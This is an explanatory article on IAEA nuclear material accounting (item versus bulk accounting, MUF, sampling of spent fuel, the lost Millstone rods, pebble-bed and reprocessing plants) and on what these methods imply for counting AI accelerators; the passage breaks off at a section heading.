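# Item accounting and bulk accounting in nuclear safeguards, and how they apply to AI accelerators

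## Two ways to keep account, and the question about AI chips

Nuclear safeguards are the checks by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. A state declares what uranium, plutonium and thorium it holds and where, and reports every change. IAEA inspectors then visit the sites, compare the reports with the operators' books, and count or measure the material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, every member state without nuclear weapons must accept these checks on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have volunteered some of their facilities for inspection.

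Nuclear safeguards use item accounting for separate, identifiable objects, which inspectors count and check for identity and integrity. Bulk accounting is for loose material, which operators and inspectors measure at inputs, at outputs and in stock to balance the totals. A reactor's fuel assemblies can be counted because they are bundles of sealed metal rods that stay intact from arrival to departure. A plant that dissolves spent fuel in acid, or presses uranium powder into pellets, has to weigh, sample and analyse its material.

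AI accelerators, the processors companies use to train and run large AI models, raise a similar problem: how to establish how many there are and who holds them. An accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 is a solid object with a serial number, so it seems to suit item accounting, as fuel assemblies do. Whether it does depends on what item accounting requires and what it can never show.

### What a state declares

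A state must send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its comprehensive safeguards agreement enters into force. It must then report each month's changes within 30 days of the end of that month. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists three objectives for these agreements: to detect any diversion of declared material, to detect undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and to detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state. Accounting is the main way to detect diversion of declared material, but it helps far less in finding undeclared material.

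The accounting unit is the material balance area, a defined area for which the operator can determine all the nuclear material that enters, leaves and is present. Most facilities are a single area, but a large fuel factory or reprocessing plant may have several. The operator reports material that crosses the boundary but does not need to report ordinary movements inside it. Material should therefore be able to cross the boundary only at points where somebody records it.

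To gauge how much missing material matters, the IAEA uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear explosive. This is currently 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20 percent uranium-235). For uranium of lower enrichment, which would need further enrichment for use in a weapon, it is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for unavoidable losses during conversion and manufacture, and the IAEA warns against confusing them with critical masses.

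### The balance

Book inventory is what the records imply should be present in a material balance area. Physical inventory is what the operator finds there by counting or measuring. The difference between them is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X the sum of all increases, Y the sum of all decreases, and PE the physical inventory at the end. The part in brackets is the book inventory. A positive MUF means the operator found less material than the book inventory, and a negative MUF means the operator found more.

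The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) illustrates the arithmetic with a sample ledger for an invented power reactor, Neptune 1. The ledger covers enriched uranium in fuel assemblies over fourteen months.

| Date | Entry | Assemblies on the books | Uranium on the books (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August 1994 | Physical inventory | 702 | 124,358 |
| 18 March 1995 | Export of 70 | 632 | 111,915 |
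| 1 April 1995 | Domestic receipt of 100 | 732 | 129,088 |
| 17 June 1995 | Domestic shipment of 34 | 698 | 123,032 |
| 24 July 1995 | Export of 70 | 628 | 110,547 |
| 20 October 1995 | Loss of 682 kg through nuclear reactions | 628 | 109,865 |
| 20 October 1995 | Physical inventory | 628 | 109,865 |

In assemblies, the balance is (702 + 100 − 174) − 628 = 0. Even this account involves more than counting, because it includes an entry for nuclear loss. Fission and other reactions in the core turned 682 kg of uranium into other elements, and the operator took that amount off the books without any assembly leaving the plant. The number of assemblies stayed at 628 while their contents changed, and the new contents are calculated from the reactor's operating data. Inspectors can confirm by eye that 628 assemblies are there, but they need instruments to confirm what is in them.

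Loose material has to be measured rather than counted. Suppose a workshop that handles plutonium powder begins the year with 60.0 kg, receives 200.0 kg and ships 205.0 kg. Its book inventory is 55.0 kg. At the end of the year, the staff clean out the equipment, weigh and analyse everything, and find 54.4 kg. The missing 0.6 kg is called material unaccounted for (MUF). A thief may have taken it, powder may have stayed in filters and pipes, or small weighing and laboratory errors may have added up over hundreds of measurements.

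According to the IAEA's glossary, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero in a material balance area that holds only items, and any other value indicates a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that should be investigated. In an area that handles bulk material, the IAEA expects a non-zero MUF because of measurement uncertainty and the nature of the processing. It compares only the bulk MUF with σMUF, the standard deviation that measurement error alone would produce.

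The handbook compares a nuclear plant with a bank. A bank can know exactly how much money it holds because each banknote has its value printed on it, but a plant operator can only estimate how much uranium is in a drum of uranium oxide. The handbook's example inventory from a bulk plant lists ten containers, numbered X01 to X10. For each, the operator has recorded a gross weight, the weight of the empty container, a net weight of about 24.47 kg, a uranium content of 87.20 percent and an enrichment of 2.9 percent. Multiplication gives 21.34 kg of uranium and 619 g of uranium-235 per container. Apart from the labels and the storage location, all the entries depend on weighing or laboratory analysis.

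These containers are numbered too, but that does not make the plant an item facility. The IAEA reserves that term for places where all the material stays in item form and the integrity of each item remains unaltered for as long as it is there. A label identifies a container, but an inspector can infer its current contents from an earlier measurement only if the container has stayed intact. Inspectors therefore use seals and cameras to preserve continuity of knowledge, the unbroken assurance that nobody has moved or changed an item since its last verification. If they lose that assurance, they may have to measure the item again.

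The two kinds of accounting can also be cheated in different ways. In a bulk plant, a diverter can take material, let it appear in the books as missing, and rely on σMUF being large enough to hide the loss. A subtler diverter can overstate the measured discards, which are material the operator writes off as waste after measuring or estimating it. If nobody checks the discards, the operator can adjust them until MUF reaches a value that raises no suspicion. Item accounting relies on counting, so there is no measurement error to hide a loss. The diverter must falsify a record, replace the missing item with a dummy, or borrow a real one from another site for the day of the inspection. The IAEA can counter borrowing by inspecting several sites at the same time.

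### Defects, and how many items to check

The IAEA defines a defect as a statistically significant difference between the declared amount of material in an item or batch and the amount inspectors measure. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing, as in a dummy fuel assembly. In a partial defect, some fraction of the material remains, as when somebody has replaced half the rods in an assembly. In a bias defect, only a small part is missing, as when somebody has scooped a few hundred grams from a drum.

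Finding a smaller defect requires a better measurement. A yes-or-no test, such as checking whether an object emits radiation within the expected range, can expose many dummies. To notice a few missing grams, an inspector has to weigh the drum and send a representative sample to a laboratory.

Inspectors seldom have time to test everything, so they draw a random sample. The IAEA's basic formula for its size is:

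n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of items to check and N the number in the group. β is the acceptable probability of missing the diversion. D is the smallest number of defective items that would give a diverter the goal amount, usually one significant quantity. Inspectors find D by dividing the goal amount by the average content of an item and rounding up.

A random sample of n items out of N misses a given defective item with probability 1 − n/N, and misses all D defective items with probability of roughly (1 − n/N)^D. Setting the latter equal to β and solving for n gives the formula. This slightly simplifies the exact calculation, because each draw without replacement changes the odds of the next.

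For example, a pond might hold 600 spent fuel assemblies, each with about 1.45 kg of plutonium, the average in a specimen shipping document in the handbook (101,586 g across 70 assemblies). A diverter who wants 8 kg must remove at least six whole assemblies, so D is 6. The IAEA commonly plans for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 percent. For 90 percent, β is 0.1, and the formula gives 600 × (1 − 0.1^(1/6)), or 191.2, which inspectors round up to 192 checks. They need 66 checks for 50 percent and 22 for 20 percent.

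The result assumes that the inspector recognises every defective item they check and that the diverter takes whole assemblies. If an instrument identifies a defect only half the time, 192 checks give a detection probability of about 65 percent instead of 90. A diverter who removed only a quarter of the plutonium from each assembly would have to tamper with at least 23. A random sample of 58 would then very probably include one of them, but the inspector would need an instrument sensitive enough to detect the missing quarter. Inspectors therefore divide their sample among methods, using quick tests on many items and precise measurements on a few.

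### Correct and complete

All of this concerns material that a state has declared. In its 2016 guidance for states with comprehensive agreements, the IAEA distinguishes the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. A declaration is correct if it accurately describes the types and quantities of the declared material, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared.

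In the sampling formula, N is the number of declared items, so inspectors have no chance of drawing an undeclared one. Suppose the state with 600 assemblies in its pond keeps 50 more in a building that it has never mentioned. Inspectors can test all 600 instead of a sample, find every one genuine, and close the balance with a MUF of zero. The declaration is correct about the 600 but false as a whole because it omits the other 50, and more checks on the 600 cannot reveal them.

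An account can reveal undeclared material only where that material touches the declared system. If an unrecorded drum is in a declared store when the inventory is taken, the physical inventory will exceed the book inventory and material unaccounted for (MUF) will be negative. The IAEA also matches the shipments that one state or material balance area reports against the receipts that another reports, and enquires when a consignment appears on only one party's books. Neither check can detect material that a state produces, moves and stores entirely outside the declared system.

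For about two decades the safeguards system largely left this problem alone. Inspectors verified that a state's initial report was correct, then went from site to site on the tacit assumption that it was also complete, according to a 2003 article for the IAEA by Richard Hooper, who managed the programme that reformed the system. That changed after the discovery of a secret weapons programme in Iraq in 1991. In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors affirmed that the agency had both the right and the obligation to verify that states' reports were complete. In 1997 it approved a model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement under which a state gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

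Judging completeness looks little like accounting. According to Hooper, analysts ask whether a country's production, imports and stocks of nuclear material fit the use implied by its declared programme. They check whether its equipment imports and research make sense for that programme, and they study satellite images, technical publications and trade journals. Inspectors collect environmental samples, which laboratories analyse for signs of undeclared activities. The state is asked to explain any inconsistency.

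Cooperation therefore matters more here than it does in a count. Hooper compares the IAEA's attempts to establish whether the initial reports from South Africa and North Korea were complete. South African authorities gave the agency a high level of help through a long and difficult review of past operations, and the review succeeded. North Korea cooperated at first but less and less as problems surfaced, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether North Korea's report was complete.

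The difference persists in the IAEA's annual findings. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, of 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force, the IAEA concluded for 75 that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others it could conclude this only for declared material, because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed. Even after decades of practice with exact definitions, on-site inspectors and a legal duty to declare, the IAEA reached a finding about completeness for little more than half of the states that accepted the strongest rules.

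### The parts of an accelerator

To make accelerators, a manufacturer prints many copies of the same circuit on a round silicon wafer, then cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. An Nvidia H100 die is about 814 square millimetres and contains 80 billion transistors. A packaging plant mounts the die beside several stacks of fast memory on a common base. The term "AI chip" often refers to this package.

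The package then goes onto a circuit board with the parts that regulate its power. In one common form of the H100, this makes a module about the size of a paperback book. A server maker typically fits eight such modules to a larger board and adds ordinary processors, network cards, power supplies and fans. The finished server can weigh more than 100 kg. The H100 also comes as a card that slots into a more conventional server.

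Each level may have its own number. The die can carry an electronic chip ID, a unique number that the factory writes permanently into the silicon. The module or card has a serial number, which the operator can also read with Nvidia's management software. The server's maker puts another number on the chassis, and the owner may add an inventory tag. An inspector could therefore treat the die, the module or card, or the server as "the item", but these need not stay together. When a technician replaces a failed module, the new one has a different serial number, but the chassis number stays the same. Reading only the chassis number doesn't verify the eight modules inside, just as reading "X01" on a drum doesn't verify the powder.

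Two of the three kinds of defect carry over easily. An empty chassis in a rack would be a gross defect, and a server with four of its eight modules missing would be a partial defect. Bias defects have no obvious counterpart, because nobody can remove 2 percent of a die and leave the rest working. The inspector would need to open the case or verify the hardware's identity electronically, but would not need to weigh it to the gram.

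Large numbers also help the inspector. Suppose a country declares a million accelerators and inspectors want to detect a loss of 10,000. D is then 10,000, and the formula gives a sample of only 231 for a detection probability of 90 percent, not many more than for the pond with 600 assemblies. Somebody would first have to choose the threshold, the counterpart of the significant quantity. Because accelerator models differ in performance, the threshold would probably have to be in a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, which expresses any accelerator as the number of H100s with the same computing performance. Inspectors would also need access to any of the million accelerators, chosen at random, wherever it was.

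That last condition is harder to meet for chips than for fuel. A fuel assembly moves rarely, between a small number of licensed sites, and each site reports the transfer. An accelerator is an ordinary commercial product that its owner can sell to a dealer, rent out, or ship abroad inside a server. Repair shops can take a board apart and reuse the die or the memory. Some units disappear from the records through theft or careless bookkeeping, and others fail and go to a recycler. No treaty obliges a state to declare any of this, and there is no agreed boundary at which someone must record it.

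The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material once it determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted too much for any relevant use, or has become practicably irrecoverable. An account of accelerators would need a comparable test for scrapped chips, because an owner could otherwise report working chips as dead, much as a plant operator can overstate measured discards.

Chips therefore have one clear advantage over powder and solutions, which is that they are discrete and numbered. Counting them involves no measurement error, so the balance should close at zero if the records are accurate. Serial numbers are less certain to help in checking whether a declaration is complete. A serial number found in the wrong place can prove that a declaration left something out, provided that somebody other than the holder has a record of the chip's manufacture or sale. If the only list is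 the holder's own, 50 undeclared servers are as invisible as 50 undeclared fuel assemblies, and unlike plutonium they emit no radiation that could reveal them.

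## Reactor fuel: assemblies, missing rods and pebbles

Power reactors are among the easiest places in the nuclear industry to account for material, partly because moving a fuel assembly takes special equipment. IAEA (1985), a booklet on the agency's methods at each type of plant, describes the light-water reactor, the common design cooled by ordinary water, as a "typical item facility". By then the agency had safeguarded about 115 of these reactors and knew them better than any other major type of plant.

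The fuel consists of ceramic uranium pellets about the size of a fingertip. The manufacturer stacks them in hollow metal tubes, welds the ends shut, and bundles these rods (also called pins) into an assembly. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2005) gives a range of 36 to 289 rods per assembly and 150 to 800 assemblies per reactor core. An assembly is about 4 metres long and can weigh more than half a ton. Each has a serial number engraved on its frame, which the operator uses to track it in the books from delivery onwards.

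### From delivery to the core

Inspectors can verify the uranium in an assembly most easily at the factory, before the manufacturer closes the rods. When the assembly reaches the power plant, the operator adds it to the book inventory. Inspectors count the assemblies in the fresh-fuel store, compare their serial numbers with the shipping papers, and test a random sample with a portable gamma-ray detector. Uranium-235 emits gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and their intensity indicates the enrichment. A steel dummy would emit no such gamma rays, and a dummy filled with natural uranium would emit too few. The detector measures only the outer rods well, so to check for rods missing from the middle, inspectors place a neutron detector around the assembly like a collar.

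The IAEA accepted an assembly's engraved serial number as identification if the frame was welded and hard to take apart. If an operator could easily dismantle the assembly and exchange its rods, the agency did not consider the number reliable and applied more detailed accounting.

Every 12 to 18 months the operator shuts the reactor down for about six weeks. Staff open the vessel, replace between a fifth and a third of the assemblies with fresh ones and rearrange the rest. For a short time the whole core is visible through the water. Inspectors count the assemblies, read their serial numbers with an underwater camera and compare the result with the operator's loading plan. After staff close the vessel, inspectors attach a seal, for example to the heavy shield above the vessel, so that nobody can reach the fuel without breaking the seal.

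From then until the next shutdown, inspectors cannot count the fuel in the core. Some reactors now run for more than a year between shutdowns, so the annual inventory can fall while the vessel is closed. According to the IAEA glossary, inspectors then leave the core under its seal, work from the list made at the last loading, and verify the fuel at the next opening. The seal also guards against undeclared plutonium production. Without changing the number of assemblies, an operator could put extra uranium rods into an assembly's empty guide tubes, irradiate them to make plutonium, and remove them during an unreported shutdown.

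### The spent-fuel pool

After several years in the core, the assembly goes to a pool of water about 12 metres deep. It now contains plutonium, which makes it more important to inspectors than when it arrived. In 1980 the IAEA estimated that a state would need about a year to turn low-enriched uranium into metal weapon parts, but one to three months for the plutonium in irradiated fuel. Annual visits are therefore too infrequent for spent fuel, and the model inspection plan in the 1985 booklet adds three interim inspections a year to the full inventory for this reason.

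At the pool, inspectors count the assemblies in their racks and compare the positions with the operator's map. Reading serial numbers under several metres of water is slow, and a convincing dummy could carry a copied number, so they also test whether the objects are really spent fuel. The simplest test uses the Cerenkov glow. Radiation from the fuel knocks electrons loose, and those that move through the water faster than light does emit a bluish light, much of it ultraviolet. From the bridge over the pool, an inspector looks straight down through a viewer that filters out most visible light and amplifies the ultraviolet, so the room lights can stay on. Spent fuel shows bright patches right next to the rods, which a non-fuel object lacks.

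The glow is too weak if the fuel has cooled for a long time or spent little time in the core, and murky water can hide it. In those cases inspectors can lower a gamma detector in a watertight steel housing over the assembly. According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the agency's equipment, inspectors look for gamma rays from caesium-137 in fuel that has cooled for more than four years, and from praseodymium-144 in fresher fuel. They compare the reading above the assembly with one above the gap beside it, because radiation from neighbouring assemblies could otherwise make a dummy look genuine.

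Neither test does much to show whether an assembly is complete. If someone replaced a few rods with steel ones, the rest would still glow and emit gamma rays. A digital version of the Cerenkov viewer measures the amount of light and can reveal that about half the rods are missing. Passive gamma emission tomography, which the IAEA approved for inspections in 2017, can detect a single missing rod. The operator's crane lowers the assembly into a ring-shaped instrument under water. Detectors in the ring rotate around the assembly and record its gamma rays from many angles, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section, much as a hospital scanner does. Each rod appears as a bright spot, and a missing rod may appear as a dark one. The rods at the centre are the hardest to see because those around them absorb much of their radiation. The image covers only one height, and the crane has to move every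 assembly the inspectors want to scan.

### Why inspectors do not start again each time

Suppose a pool holds 1,000 spent assemblies with about 4.5 kg of plutonium in each, a typical figure for a large pressurised-water reactor. One assembly contains less than the significant quantity of 8 kg and two contain more, so D, the number a diverter must take, is 2. If the acceptable chance of missing the diversion is 10 percent, the sampling formula gives:

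n = 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/2)) = 683.8

Inspectors must therefore check 684 assemblies, more than two-thirds of the pool. The exact calculation gives the same number. In the earlier example of 600 assemblies with 1.45 kg of plutonium each, the diverter had to take six, so checking about a third of the assemblies was enough. When each item contains more plutonium, a diverter needs fewer items, and the diversion is harder to detect by sampling.

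The required sample size depends just as strongly on how the diverter removes the fuel. The table applies the same formula to the same pool, assuming that each assembly has 264 fuel rods and that the diverter replaces whatever is removed with dummies.

| What the diverter takes from each affected assembly | Plutonium taken per assembly | Assemblies affected (D) | Checks needed for 90 percent detection | Instrument able to notice |
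|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the rods | 4.5 kg | 2 | 684 | Cerenkov viewer or gamma detector |
| Half the rods | 2.25 kg | 4 | 438 | Digital Cerenkov viewer |
| One rod | 17 g | about 470 | 5 | Tomography |

Tomography is slow, but inspectors need it for only a handful of assemblies. They can use the quick tests for the large sample, though even at five minutes each, 684 checks take 57 hours. The IAEA plan allowed five to eight person-days for the annual inventory, including the fresh fuel and the core. Repeating the full sample at all four inspections would require 2,736 checks a year at a single pool.

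Seals and cameras avoid most of this work. A spent assembly is so radioactive that it can only leave the pool in a large, heavy container, which a camera is very unlikely to miss. After verifying the pool once, inspectors can leave cameras running, return after three months, and compare the images of containers arriving or leaving with the operator's records. If the two match and the cameras have worked throughout, the earlier measurements still hold. This continuity of knowledge lets inspectors check container movements instead of measuring 1,000 assemblies again.

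To apply a wire seal, an inspector threads a wire through the lid or door and closes its ends inside a tamper-indicating cap. A laboratory in Vienna later examines a sample of the caps. Electronic seals use a loop of optical fibre instead and record the date, time and duration of every opening. A broken seal of either kind shows only that somebody may have had access. The IAEA did not treat it as evidence that material was missing, and inspectors measured the contents again to check.

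Cameras also fail, or somebody switches off the lights. The model plan allowed two to three person-days to re-establish a reactor's inventory afterwards. That is manageable at one pool, but not in a case such as Iran, where inspectors have lost access to far more.

Inspectors depend on seals even more when the fuel leaves the pool. After about five years of cooling, an operator who needs space can move assemblies into dry casks, steel containers with thick shielding that hold from 7 to 68 assemblies and can weigh 125 tons. Inspectors watch the loading, or verify the contents and seal the cask, even if it is only partly filled. The assemblies are then out of sight, and the shielding blocks most of the radiation that instruments would measure. A cask with 24 of the assemblies in the example would contain 108 kg of plutonium, more than 13 significant quantities, so D is 1 and the formula would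 require inspectors to reopen 90 casks in every 100. Instead, the IAEA commonly uses two independent systems, such as two different seals, so that inspectors don't have to reopen a cask if one system fails.

### Two rods at Millstone

All these procedures treat the assembly as the item. In 2000 the owner of Millstone Unit 1, a closed reactor in Connecticut, discovered that fuel rods separated from their assembly were missing. The case did not involve IAEA inspectors. The United States is a nuclear-weapon state, and its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) enforces national accounting rules meant to prevent loss and theft. The rules required operators to record the location of their nuclear material and to take a physical inventory at least every 12 months.

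In September 1972 seawater got into the reactor's cooling system, and the owner asked the fuel supplier, General Electric, to find out what the salt had done. *Licensee Event Report (LER) 2000-002-02* (2001), filed by Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, which later bought the plant, reconstructs what followed. In October 1972 General Electric's staff took apart assembly MS-557 in the pool and put its 49 rods into seven special containers, damaging one rod in the process. When they rebuilt the assembly in April 1974, they left out that rod and the centre rod, which no longer fitted. They put a dummy in the centre and left the other position empty. MS-557 kept its number, but it now held 47 of its 49 fuel rods.

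The two loose rods, each about 4 metres long and as thick as a finger, stayed in a container in the pool. In May 1979 an engineer wrote cards for them, and staff drew them on pool maps dated February and April 1980. A map from September 1980 does not show them, and investigators found no later record of them.

Staff noticed the gap 20 years later, when they reconciled the records with the pool before moving fuel to dry storage. According to *EA-02-014* (2002), the NRC letter proposing a fine, engineers first saw in June 2000 that the two rods were not where the records placed them, and assumed a paperwork error. In September they searched the recorded locations and did not find the rods. The company told the NRC informally in November and formally in December, although the rules required a report within 30 days.

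The search cost $9 million, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and did not find the rods. The final report left four possible locations: the pool itself, a General Electric laboratory in California, and radioactive waste sites in South Carolina and Washington state. The company thought workers had most likely mistaken the rods for power range monitors, long thin instruments that measure the neutrons in the core. NRC staff had pointed out in 2001 that workers routinely cut such monitors into shorter pieces before packing them as waste. In that case, workers cut up the rods in autumn 1979, and the pieces left with other scrap between 1985 and 1992. The maps from early 1980 fit this explanation only if whoever drew them copied older records without looking for the rods in the water.

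The NRC agreed that the rods were most likely at a licensed waste site. It found no evidence of theft and no realistic danger to the public, but called the loss of such radioactive fuel "unprecedented". It tripled the normal penalty of $96,000 to $288,000 and refused to reduce it, because the operator had missed chances to find the error in 1979 and 1980.

The two rods contained 40.2 g of plutonium, about half a percent of a significant quantity, so a diverter would have needed nearly 400 such rods. The case is relevant to safeguards because the annual inventories missed the loss for two decades. Staff had based the inventories on records that no longer included the rods, and checking a pool against a list does not reveal that an entry is missing from the list. This is another example of the completeness problem, here within a single building and with no intention to deceive.

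The rods also left Millstone in scrap that nobody was checking for fuel. Staff did not write them off as a measured discard because they did not know the scrap contained nuclear material. In its *Reply to a Notice of Violation* (2002), Dominion Nuclear Connecticut, the new owner, reported that it had temporarily stopped disposing of irradiated hardware and would require staff to verify each irradiated component before it went into a disposal container.

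### Vermont Yankee, Humboldt Bay and the unit of account

After Millstone, the NRC told its inspectors to ask other plants about loose rods. In early 2004 they asked the operator of Vermont Yankee about two pieces of rod, roughly 23 and 45 cm long, that its records listed in a container on the pool floor. The operator looked inside with a borescope, a thin optical probe, and did not find them. In July, staff found them in a different container in the same pool. According to NRC's *EA-04-174* (2005), the pieces had been out of place for more than 24 years. The NRC recorded a violation but did not impose a fine, because the fuel had never left the pool. A company representative told GAO that the search and review cost several million dollars.

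In this case the records listed the missing objects, but the annual inventory failed because nobody had checked that they were in the container. At Millstone the list itself was deficient, so checking the listed places more carefully would not have helped. An item account needs a complete list and someone to compare each entry with the object.

At Humboldt Bay, a California reactor shut down since 1976, records conflicted over the location of three 46 cm segments that staff had cut from a fuel rod in 1968. A plant record from that year placed them in the pool, but shipping papers from 1969 indicated that the whole assembly, segments included, had been sent for reprocessing. The operator, Pacific Gas and Electric, noticed the conflict in 2004 and could not determine where the segments were. In *EA-05-166* (2005), the NRC concluded that they had most likely gone to a low-level waste site before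 1989, and proposed a $96,000 penalty. It also accepted the company's argument that cutting the rod had contributed to the loss.

These cases support the idea that item accounting fails when somebody takes apart the item being counted. In all three, GAO noted, the missing fuel consisted of loose rods or segments that staff had removed from assemblies. An assembly is hard to misplace because it needs a crane, fits a rack of its own size and appears on every map. None of this is true of a segment the length of a forearm, which can lie unseen in a bucket.

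Taking assemblies apart does not always lead to a loss, however. Of 70 American sites that the NRC reviewed, 65 had removed rods or rebuilt assemblies, and only a handful reported missing fuel. The missing Millstone rods had their own serial numbers, BKO136 and BPO406, but the routine annual fuel count did not cover them. Humboldt Bay also lost track of an intact neutron detector that contained a trace of nuclear material, so even a whole object can disappear if the inventory does not cover it. The failure lies in removing parts from an assembly without entering them in the account as new items. IAEA reporting rules provide for this step, called rebatching, and the 1985 booklet made it a point of measurement at any reactor where operators could dismantle assemblies.

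American operators had similar advice. A 1974 industry standard, which the NRC endorsed in 1975, called for all control records to identify separately any fuel that was not part of an assembly. The regulations did not specify how to track loose rods or conduct a physical inventory. Some plants compared every serial number with the records, but an inspector told GAO that the annual inventory at one site was an office review of paperwork. The NRC stopped routine inspections of these accounts in 1988. Its officials regarded spent fuel as "self protecting" because it was too heavy and radioactive for anyone to steal. This is a good argument when applied to assemblies, but it is weaker for short segments.

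After Millstone, NRC inspectors often could not confirm that containers held the loose rods listed for them, because the lids were closed or the water was too cloudy. By early 2005 the agency had marked at least 19 sites for closer examination. GAO recommended specific requirements for loose rods, and the NRC agreed to write guidance and revise its inspection procedures. An accelerator removed from its server board raises a similar problem, and whether it can be accounted for also depends on whether it has its own entry in the records.

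### Fuel by the hundred thousand

Pebble-bed reactors use graphite balls, called pebbles, instead of fuel assemblies. Each pebble is about the size of a tennis ball and contains thousands of tiny coated uranium particles. Germany operated two such reactors in the 1980s, and China's HTR-PM plant, in commercial operation since 2023, has two more. Each HTR-PM reactor holds about 420,000 pebbles, with 7 g of uranium in each. Machinery feeds the pebbles in at the top, and they sink slowly through the core and drop out at the bottom. There an instrument measures the gamma rays from each pebble to estimate how much of its fuel has been used. The system then returns the pebble to the top or sends it to storage. A pebble may pass through the core 15 times, and the reactor can keep running throughout.

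Machines refuel Candu reactors, a Canadian design, at full power by pushing short fuel bundles through horizontal tubes. Inspectors never see the core open, so they cannot count the fuel in it as they would in a light-water reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA instead installs monitors that register bundles as they leave the core and count them as they enter the storage pool. Inspectors can still verify individual bundles in the pool, because each weighs more than 20 kg and has a number, and a typical core contains fewer than 5,000.

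Pebbles carry no serial numbers. An engraving would have to survive years of rubbing against other pebbles at high temperature. Researchers have suggested identifying each pebble by the arrangement of the particles inside it, which an X-ray scan could record, but the operator would have to scan every pebble entering or leaving the reactor. Without identities, an inspector who finds a pebble in storage cannot tell when it arrived or whether it is one the operator declared.

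Inspectors cannot draw a random sample of pebbles from a reactor core, because the core is hot and sealed. A fully used pebble contains roughly a tenth of a gram of plutonium, so a diverter would need about 80,000 of them for one significant quantity. With N at 420,000 and D at 80,000, the formula gives a sample of only 13 pebbles for 90 percent detection, but it assumes that inspectors know how many pebbles there are and can draw any one of them at random. The sample would also catch only substitutes. If a diverter had taken pebbles without replacing them, all 13 could be genuine.

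The total therefore matters, and at this scale it is itself a measurement, subject to error. If each pebble passes through the core 15 times, counters at the top and bottom will each register about 6.3 million passages before all the fuel has been replaced once. If one counter misses one pebble in every thousand, the two totals will differ by about 6,300 even though nothing is missing. An inspector would have to judge whether the difference is larger than counting error alone can explain, as inspectors do for powder using σMUF. Broken pebbles add to the uncertainty because operators have to collect and weigh the fragments and dust.

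Safeguards designers therefore combine item and bulk accounting. They treat a sealed drum of fresh pebbles as an item with a number, a weight and a declared quantity of uranium. Once the operator empties the drum into the feed system, the designers treat the pebbles as a flow and rely on counters, the gamma measurement at the outlet, and calculations of how much plutonium the reactor has made. When used pebbles fill a storage canister, the operator closes it and inspectors seal it. The sealed canister is then an item.

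The reactor's interior is therefore close to a bulk plant, even though everything in it is a solid, separate object. Fuel assemblies suit item accounting because an inspector can identify each one, get to it at some point in its life, and finish counting within a few days. An inspector can do none of these things with pebbles in the core.

The small plutonium content of each pebble partly makes up for this. The 6,300 pebbles in the example would contain about 630 g of plutonium, less than a tenth of a significant quantity, so even a mediocre counter could reveal a large diversion. The 80,000 pebbles needed for a significant quantity would weigh some 16 tonnes and fill about 15 cubic metres, which would be hard to move past a camera unnoticed. It would be harder to detect an operator adding pebbles. Pebbles filled with natural uranium could go through the core once and come out with plutonium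 better suited to weapons than that in normal spent fuel, while the number of declared pebbles stayed the same. To find the extra ones, inspectors would have to rely on the gamma instrument at the outlet, which should give an unusual reading for a pebble that contained natural uranium and had passed through only once.

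## Reprocessing plants: measuring plutonium in solution

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent fuel assemblies so that the operator can separate the plutonium and use it in new fuel. Inspectors can count the assemblies that arrive and the sealed cans of plutonium powder that leave. Between those two points there are no items to count, so every figure in the accounts comes from a measurement or an estimate.

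### Where the plutonium goes

Remotely operated machines chop the fuel rods into short pieces, which drop into hot nitric acid. The acid dissolves the fuel and leaves the hulls, the empty pieces of metal tube. The solution flows to an accountancy tank, where staff measure its plutonium for the first time. Until then, the books list only the amount the reactor's operator calculated from the fuel's history in the core. The gap between the two amounts is called the shipper/receiver difference. An organic solvent then extracts the plutonium and uranium, and almost everything else stays behind as high-level liquid waste. Further steps separate the plutonium from the uranium and turn it into oxide powder.

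Some plutonium does not follow this route. A little stays in the hulls, a little leaves with the liquid waste, and some coats the inside of the equipment. Hold-up is the material that remains in the equipment after staff have emptied it. The IAEA requires operators to include hold-up in the physical inventory, but they mostly estimate it with models, which are less accurate than ordinary measurements. Plutonium that has plated onto the walls of fixed pipes may come out only when the operator dismantles the plant.

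The estimates can be far off. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) describes a plutonium fuel plant at Cadarache in France that closed in 2004. Its operator, Areva, expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handled the powder. By October 2009 the clean-up had yielded 22 kg, and France's Atomic Energy Commission projected that the total might reach 39 kg.

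Measuring the plutonium in a tank takes several steps, each with its own error. Staff determine the volume of liquid, draw a small sample, and have a laboratory find the concentration of plutonium in it. *Nuclear Material Measurement Techniques and Equipment*, a training course for nuclear specialists (Solodov, Ford and colleagues, 2011), explains that staff must stir the tank vigorously before sampling so that the sample is typical of the whole. The laboratory may add a known amount of a rare isotope such as plutonium-244 to the sample. The more plutonium the sample originally contained, the smaller the added isotope's share of the total, so the laboratory can calculate the original amount from that share.

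Hulls and scrap are harder to measure because no small sample is typical of them. Staff can measure a whole container from outside by counting the neutrons it emits, but moisture and light elements in the scrap produce extra neutrons and distort the count. According to Kuperman and colleagues, such measurements had errors of 10 to 50 percent for heavily contaminated plutonium scrap at Tokai in Japan.

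### How errors combine into σMUF

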